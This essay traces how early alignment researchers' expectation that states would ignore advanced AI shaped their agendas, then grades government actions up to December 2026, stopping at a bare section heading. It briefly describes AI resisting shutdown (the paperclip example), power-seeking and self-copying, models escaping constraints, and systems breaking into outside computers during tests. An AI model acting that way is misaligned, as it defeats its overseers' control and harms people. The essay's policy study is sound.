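# How beliefs about whether states would notice AI shaped alignment research agendas

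## Alignment research and the people who set its early priorities

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend. A small group of people took it up in the early 2000s, more than a decade before mainstream computer science paid it much attention. Many of them held the passivity assumption, the belief that states will not notice advanced AI, or will do nothing effective about it, before it is too late.

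### Alignment, AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The standard example of misalignment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a very capable machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop anyone from interfering, since that would reduce the number of paperclips. A more modest goal does not obviously help. If the owner asks for one million paperclips and then a shutdown, the machine can never be sure that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and to convert ever more of the planet into counting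 equipment.

In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell described the danger as a machine intensely pursuing exactly the goal that people had programmed, when that goal was flawed. This scenario does not depend on malice or on the machine misreading its instructions. Early researchers called the task of avoiding this danger "Friendly AI". The word "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the work began.

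Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not an AGI because it could only play chess. An AGI could draft a contract, debug a program, and plan an experiment. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", so it would outdo the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at negotiation.

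Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". People disagree about how quickly this would happen. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that each improvement would help an AI find more, and they expected this to outweigh the slowdown as the easy improvements ran out. They also thought that software was the missing ingredient, and that by the time someone wrote it, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies. GiveWell was less sure and cited chess, where programs took decades to climb from the level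 of the top few tens of thousands of players to a level above every human.

The speed of AI progress affects how many projects can keep up. If one company's system went from roughly human level to superintelligence over a weekend, its rivals would have no time to catch up and government officials would have no time to meet. If the same progress took ten years, many companies and several states would probably own systems of similar strength along the way, and officials would have watched it happen.

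A research agenda is a stated list of problems to work on, with the reasons for choosing them. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues contains an early one, with four programmes:

- designs for an AI that keeps its goals stable while it rewrites its own code;
- computer emulations of the brains of particular people whose motivations are known;
- models of AI risk that draw on game theory, economics and computer security;
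- better institutions, including methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had suggested in 2000 that the world regulate and restrict technologies such as AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that the benefits of AI, and the competitive advantage it would bring, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Their institute had "thus" made Friendly AI its main approach, so its technical programme rested partly on a judgement about states. This judgement is milder than the passivity assumption, because governments could notice a danger and still fail to enforce a treaty, and because the fourth programme gives them a role.

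A researcher who fully accepts the assumption that states would not notice AI expects no ministry to pay for a large research programme and no law to make a careless laboratory wait. On this view, the people already working on the problem have to solve it with private donations before anyone switches on the first dangerous system, and whoever builds that system has to adopt the solution voluntarily. A colleague who expects states to act can count on regulation to give researchers more time. That colleague might also work on tools that only a state could use, such as a way to check whether a foreign country is keeping to a limit on AI training. The two could therefore choose different problems even if they agreed on every technical question.

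### 2000 to 2012: a handful of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the field's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own account (2024), the founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem.

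From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, which grew into the community blog LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. For most of its history, MIRI wanted to reach people who might do technical work themselves.

Unlike MIRI, the other early centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), was part of a university, though it fitted there uneasily. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a wealthy technology writer, given through a new school at the university. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Much of its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European grant paid for it. AI became a main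 focus almost by accident, after Bostrom started a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. In January 2011 he spoke at FHI's first AI conference, where the organisers passed round an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. So from the start, people who meant to build AGI knew people who feared it.

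No reliable headcount exists for these years, but a later estimate gives an upper bound. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) at first put the number of full-time technical researchers in 2015 at about 50. A reader who was around then recalled 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The estimate had counted each organisation's current staff as if they had all been there since its founding. Before 2013 the true number must have been smaller than 30, perhaps much smaller.

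### 2013 to 2022: a small profession

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and took up mathematics. Its new agenda, Agent Foundations, covered questions such as how an idealised reasoning system should make decisions and how it could trust a modified version of itself. Open Philanthropy, which later became the field's largest donor, described this agenda as "highly theoretical". Bostrom's book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it in public. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, to pass on to researchers.

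Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) is the same organisation, renamed in November 2025. Its staff first surveyed AI risk in GiveWell's 2015 overview, and one of their observations bears directly on the passivity assumption. The overview covered how governments might use advanced AI for surveillance, cyberattack or war, and the staff understood that MIRI and FHI had not made such scenarios a major focus. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the project and later a founder of Anthropic, thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. There were exceptions, such as a 2009 talk on arms control and intelligence explosions by Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper. But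 on the whole the two oldest groups seem to have thought little about states even as users of the technology, let alone as its regulators.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the whole field's spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI. Spending reached $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject, most of them very small. At the end of 2016 MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others had launched in December 2015, had about one. Total spending doubled in 2016, but budgets for strategy work grew by only about 20%.

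Open Philanthropy then changed the scale of funding. Its yearly giving to technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021, according to the dataset in *A genealogy of AI safety*. The 2017 figure overstates how much research there was, because $30 million of it was a single grant to OpenAI for general support. FHI also received grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. With so much money coming from one source, a few people's judgement about which problems mattered could shape everyone else's work.

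The kind of research also changed. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the landmarks of 2016. The paper sets out an agenda that starts from ordinary machine learning, and one of its problems is how to train a cleaning robot not to knock over a vase that is in its way. Around this time, several researchers left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2021, Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to both build advanced AI and study its safety. MIRI began a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, but its leaders said at the end of 2020 that it had largely failed.

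Some people did study government during these years. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become an independent centre. According to Sandberg, the motive was that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, because someone would still have to make sure developers used it.

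Estimates of the field's size vary. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collects several for technical work alone: about 30 people in 2017, about 50 in 2020, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. Its own estimate for 2022 is 300 technical researchers, plus another 100 people in policy and other non-technical work. The 2022 figures for technical work differ by up to a factor of three, so they establish little more than the order of magnitude. Even at the highest estimate, the field was small enough for most people to know most of the others, and technical researchers outnumbered everyone else by three to one.

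### Since 2023: a public issue

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months newspapers and legislatures were discussing the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing this risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI made policy and public communication its top priority that year, partly because government action now looked more likely.

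Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its farewell page, AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once struggled at the margins of a single philosophy department.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time workers by 2025, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. Technical staff had doubled in three years, and non-technical staff had grown fivefold. The author used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, but called the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. The count for companies, which includes 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, is probably low because it leaves out the many employees who spend only part of their time on safety.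 In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reckoned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The field's employers had also changed. The largest technical team in the 2025 count, with 50 people, belonged to the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Office had another 50 non-technical staff. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023. The grants in that dataset total about $242 million for 2022 and 2023, and about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, with public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States among the sources.

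## What it means for a state to notice AI, and what states did up to 2026

A person can reject the first half of the passivity assumption, that states will not notice advanced AI, and still accept the second, that they will do nothing effective in time. Arguments about whether governments have "woken up" to AI often miss this distinction because people use the same word for very different behaviour. A president who talks about superintelligence at the United Nations and a regulator who stops a company from training a dangerous system have both noticed AI, but only the regulator has given researchers more time.

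### Attention, understanding, intervention and restraint

Four grades of noticing are worth separating:

- attention, when officials talk about advanced AI in speeches, hearings or reports;
- understanding, when they grasp the specific risk, which for alignment researchers is a misaligned system that people cannot stop;
- intervention, when the state funds AI, buys it, regulates it or takes control of it;
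- restraint, when the state actually limits dangerous development.

Each of these can occur without the next. On 29 September 2026 US President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its letters, websites and reports. The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had polled his social media followers on the new name. The order shows that a head of state was paying attention to AI, but renaming the technology does not affect whether anyone can control it.

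In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described an unlikely but extreme case in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. So he understood the risk but chose not to intervene for the time being.

Intervention without restraint is the most common combination, and it can make AI arrive sooner. In November 2025 Trump set up the Genesis Mission. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes it as a joint effort by the federal government, technology companies and universities to turn government data into scientific discoveries. Anyone who had predicted that states would ignore AI, or hoped that their attention would slow it down, would have been wrong about this programme.

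A state can slow AI down without understanding the danger, so it need not move through the grades in order. Britain and Italy both held AI back for reasons unrelated to machines escaping control. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had largely failed to deliver on its promises, and the council cut funding for AI research. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy.

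Different parts of a government can also respond to AI in different ways. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to take Anthropic's models out of military work, while the National Security Agency (NSA) went on working with the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). It is therefore safer to grade particular acts than to ask what "the government" knows.

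### Military money and the 2016 report

The US armed forces noticed AI almost as soon as it existed. In 1958 the Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early learning machine it was funding, and the *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected a future version to be "conscious of its existence". From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology several million dollars a year for computing research that included AI. It also supported laboratories at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on goals such as a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots.

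For its first decades, AI in America depended heavily on the state, so the idea that governments would overlook it needs qualifying. The funders wanted useful military tools and did not plan for a machine more capable than its makers. When results disappointed them, they cut the money.

Officials first took up superintelligence at length in October 2016, when President Barack Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report gave a fair account of the idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people might lose control of their future or even die out. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about it "should have little impact on current policy".

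They reasoned that the sensible policies were nearly the same whether or not the fears were justified. On this view, a government prepares for speculative risks by dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and funding long-term research. The report also recommended that companies keep the government informed about progress and warn it when important milestones seemed close.

This document does not fully support either side of the argument. It shows that the White House had heard of the problem two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the strong claim that states would not notice was already false. But officials did almost nothing about it, and the reason they gave was how far away they expected general AI to be. That might have been a reasonable choice if general AI had been fifty years away.

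The next administration was less patient with the subject. *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Vanian, 2018) reported in May 2018 that the White House had announced Trump's first AI task force. At the meeting where it was announced, Michael Kratsios, then a deputy technology adviser, said the administration was not in the business of "conquering imaginary beasts". By December 2026 Kratsios was the director of the White House science office, and that month he attended a meeting at which the government and six companies set dates for outside safety audits.

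### Chips, reporting and Bletchley, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule set thresholds for a chip's processing power and for how fast it could exchange data with other chips, and these covered the Nvidia processors that most AI developers wanted. Because training an advanced model takes thousands of such chips, the rule directly limited China's AI development, and did so far more forcefully than most early alignment researchers seem to have expected.

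The controls were meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said three weeks earlier that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls restricted Chinese developers but not American ones. Whether this lowers the risk from AI depends on whether a larger lead gives American companies time to be careful or a reason to move faster. The policy has also yielded to commercial pressure. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could previously sell there, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

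Attention to AI rose sharply after ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023. Within two weeks of the statement, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the alarm bells over AI "deafening" and proposed new international bodies. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Guterres presented the statement as the settled view of experts who disagreed deeply, even about whether AGI would transform society. Although leaders were talking about AI a great deal, many of the people who advised them still did not believe in AGI. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies pursued it in earnest.

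In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used a Cold War law on defence production to make part of this compulsory. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, slightly more than any developer was known to have used at the time, had to tell the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

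The order did not let anyone stop a training run. It combined safety measures with measures to improve American innovation and competition, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Biden further pursued innovation and competition in September 2024, when the White House (2024) set up a task force on data centres after a meeting on building AI infrastructure in the United States. Officials at the meeting said this infrastructure was vital for national security and for making AI safe. The administration was therefore trying to monitor the largest training runs while helping companies build the capacity for larger ones.

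Two days after Biden signed the order, Sunak opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. It listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk. The phrase could have come from an alignment paper, which is good evidence that at least the officials who drafted it understood the problem. The declaration committed its signatories only to further talks, and those later moved away from safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing statement.

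### Binding law in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive law on general-purpose models in a Western jurisdiction. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, barely dealt with such models because it classified AI by use, treating hiring software as high-risk but not spam filters. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release, despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted companies to regulate themselves. The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley wording on control and alignment.

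All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this and lists loss of control among the risks developers should examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

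These duties arrived in stages:

- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply to new general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher;
- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before August 2025 have to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the dates for general-purpose models.

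Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, though having this legal power does not mean the Commission will use it. The duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A laboratory in California that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research might have few obligations to the Commission. This gap matters because a fast takeoff, one of the scenarios that alignment researchers fear most, would begin in just that situation.

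California, where several of the leading developers are based, tried to legislate against that danger. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

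The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that size was a poor guide to danger, since a small model in a sensitive role could do more harm than a large one answering simple questions. This is a fair criticism of the threshold but a less persuasive reason for having no law, because a threshold that was easy to apply could have been a starting point.

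Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53. It took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly closes the gap left by the European rules. A violation costs at most $1 million, a trivial amount for these companies, and the law does not allow officials to stop a model. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California puts the law into practice could still have effects around the world.

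SB 53 requires AI developers to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have restricted what they could do. The difference is a fair measure of what was politically possible in 2025 in California, the most relevant American state.

### Washington, January 2025 to July 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report large training runs. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finalized it. In December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By the start of 2026 the federal government was buying AI, promoting it and defending it from regulators, which seemed to strongly support the second half of the passivity assumption.

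Anthropic's Mythos model changed this. In April 2026 the company told officials that Mythos could find software flaws that criminals or hostile states might use to attack essential computer networks. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

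Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government up to 90 days to review new models. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the delay would help China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

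The text of that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the clearest guide to what the administration was willing to do in public. Officials were to build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump also specified that nothing in that section of the order authorised a compulsory licence or permit for new AI models. Insurance Journal noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing.

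Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to do something much closer to licensing. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a more limited version that the company had released to the public that week. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but the company suspended both models for everybody to be sure of complying. The Associated Press (2026) called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

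The concern was again hacking. According to Greenberg Traurig's legal analysis *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the government was worried about a possible way around the model's safeguards, and that the company had received no detailed written support for this worry. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose.

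Two weeks later the government eased the ban on Mythos 5 for a small group of computer network defenders, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to government-approved customers, of whom there were about 20. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal way to release models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing company by company who could use the newest AI: "No law. No process. No oversight." These details come from O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

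How far the arrangement amounted to control is disputed. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models, a choice that companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the government gave approvals for private releases. The official was formally right, since the June order had not required approval, but companies had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight and had reason to follow the government's wishes anyway.

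June 2026 is the most important episode in the American record for the passivity assumption. A government that opposed regulation took a leading model away from its users within days of its release, without a new law, which shows how quickly a state can act once it is frightened. But the measure only limited who could use the models. Anthropic remained free to train the next one, and had released Fable 5.2 by November. The government's reason for the restriction was unrelated to alignment, and for some users it lasted only weeks.

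Meanwhile, other parts of the government were pushing AI forward. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents as a way to build the world's leading AI-enabled military. Trump said in June that the administration would look into giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half of the largest firms' stock. A state that owned part of an AI company would have a great deal of control over it and a financial reason to want it to grow. In July officials opened a clearinghouse where developers and operators of essential services could share software flaws that AI had found. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)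 describes it as fulfilling the June order.

### From "hoax" to outside auditors

The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then AI systems had broken into outside companies' computers during tests, and AI safety had become a national political issue. Trump's own statements kept changing. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

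Two weeks later Trump met the heads of the main developers, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement included alignment, whereas the June order had dealt almost entirely with cyberattacks. But as a form of control, it was close to what Biden had obtained from seven companies in July 2023.

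On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of four officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy. ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* presents it as a way to lead the AI race. Reuters reported that in early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management and also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

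These remarks are less contradictory than they look, because Trump wanted to be able to intervene case by case without rules that would bind everyone, including the White House. The task force's first results fit that reading. In early December it agreed with the companies that by 31 December 2026 each would form a team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and every pledge is still voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

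Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the first week of December 2026. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

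The proposals became much stronger in the first days of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent bodies to check the models;
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which in the view of Hashim and colleagues would put the administration's existing practice into law;
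- the SAFE AI Act, a draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to cover AI development. It would let officials demand meaningful human oversight of AI research, so they could in effect prohibit a company from handing its research over to machines. This is close to what an alignment researcher afraid of a fast takeoff would want from a state. But most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after passage, and Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September. If the bill took a year to pass, those measures would start in mid-2029. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately after passage, and it may be the most valuable clause for anyone with short timelines.

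### London and Beijing

Britain has been readier than most countries to discuss loss of control but slow to legislate about it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and the government had still not introduced an AI bill when a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Instead, it relied on a government institute whose staff test models by agreement with the companies. A state that relies on voluntary access can lose it if another state objects. Also in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

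In a speech on 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles before a British bill. The speech showed a better understanding of AI than almost any earlier statement by a head of government, but it does not yet commit British developers to anything.

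China's State Council published a publicly funded plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In August 2023, before Biden's order or the EU's Act, Chinese regulators began to require many developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This gave them more power over releases than any American official had at the time. The rules' main purpose was political, since they require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company could wait months for permission to launch because its model discussed the wrong subjects, but the rules did not cover models used only internally, even if they had dangerous abilities.

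Concern about losing control of AI came later. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee listed AI systems copying themselves and seeking power among possible future risks. The State Council had put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and on 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said, according to the news site ifeng, that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in a party journal is not a rule,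 and it may either prepare the way for policy or argue a position that loses the debate.

### The grade each government reached

The table lists events by date and gives the highest grade each one reached. A bill or proposal is graded on what its sponsors understood, because it has not yet changed what anyone is allowed to do.

| Event | Date | What it did or required | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
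| US military funding | from the late 1950s | Paid for much early AI research | Intervention, speeding AI up |
| *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | October 2016 | Discussed superintelligence; put no duties on developers | Some understanding |
| US chip export controls | October 2022 | Licences for selling advanced chips to China | Restraint of a rival |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Intervention, with control of release |
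| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports on the largest training runs and on safety tests | Intervention |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Nothing binding | Understanding |
| California's SB 1047 | vetoed September 2024 | Would have required a shutdown ability and prohibited unreasonably risky releases | Understanding |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Intervention, with a power to restrain |
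| California's SB 53 | in force January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Intervention |
| US order on frontier models | June 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Intervention |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | Restraint of access, partly lifted in two weeks |
| US order on the name "super intelligence" | September 2026 | New wording in federal documents | Attention |
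| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | Voluntary audits and internal controls | Understanding |
| *Qiushi* essay | November 2026 | Nothing binding | Understanding |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Nothing binding yet | Understanding |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills | December 2026 | Would let a regulator block dangerous models | Understanding |

The record supports the view that the US federal government intervenes in AI. It has funded, bought and promoted AI, and withheld it for a few weeks. It has also shown it can act within days, but it has not limited what American companies may train.

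The European Union also reaches intervention, and its approach is steadier because its duties are set in law, specify the risk, and do not depend on one leader's mood. If the Commission withdraws a model on safety grounds, the EU will be the first government to reach restraint of release under a standing law written for that purpose.

The United Kingdom reaches the level of understanding. It has also intervened, in the widest sense, by spending public money on testing and research, but it has no binding rule for developers of advanced models.

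China reaches the level of intervention. It has had more power over AI releases than the other three, and has had it for longer. Its official writers now describe loss of control in terms alignment researchers would recognise, but its binding rules still mostly serve other purposes.

The prediction that states would fail to notice AI is wrong for all four states, and was probably wrong about the United States by 2016. None of the four had limited the development of dangerous AI by its own companies by December 2026, but the prediction that they would do nothing effective in time can't be judged yet, because "in time" depends on when the dangerous systems arrive.

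## Arguments that states would stay passive, and the replies to them

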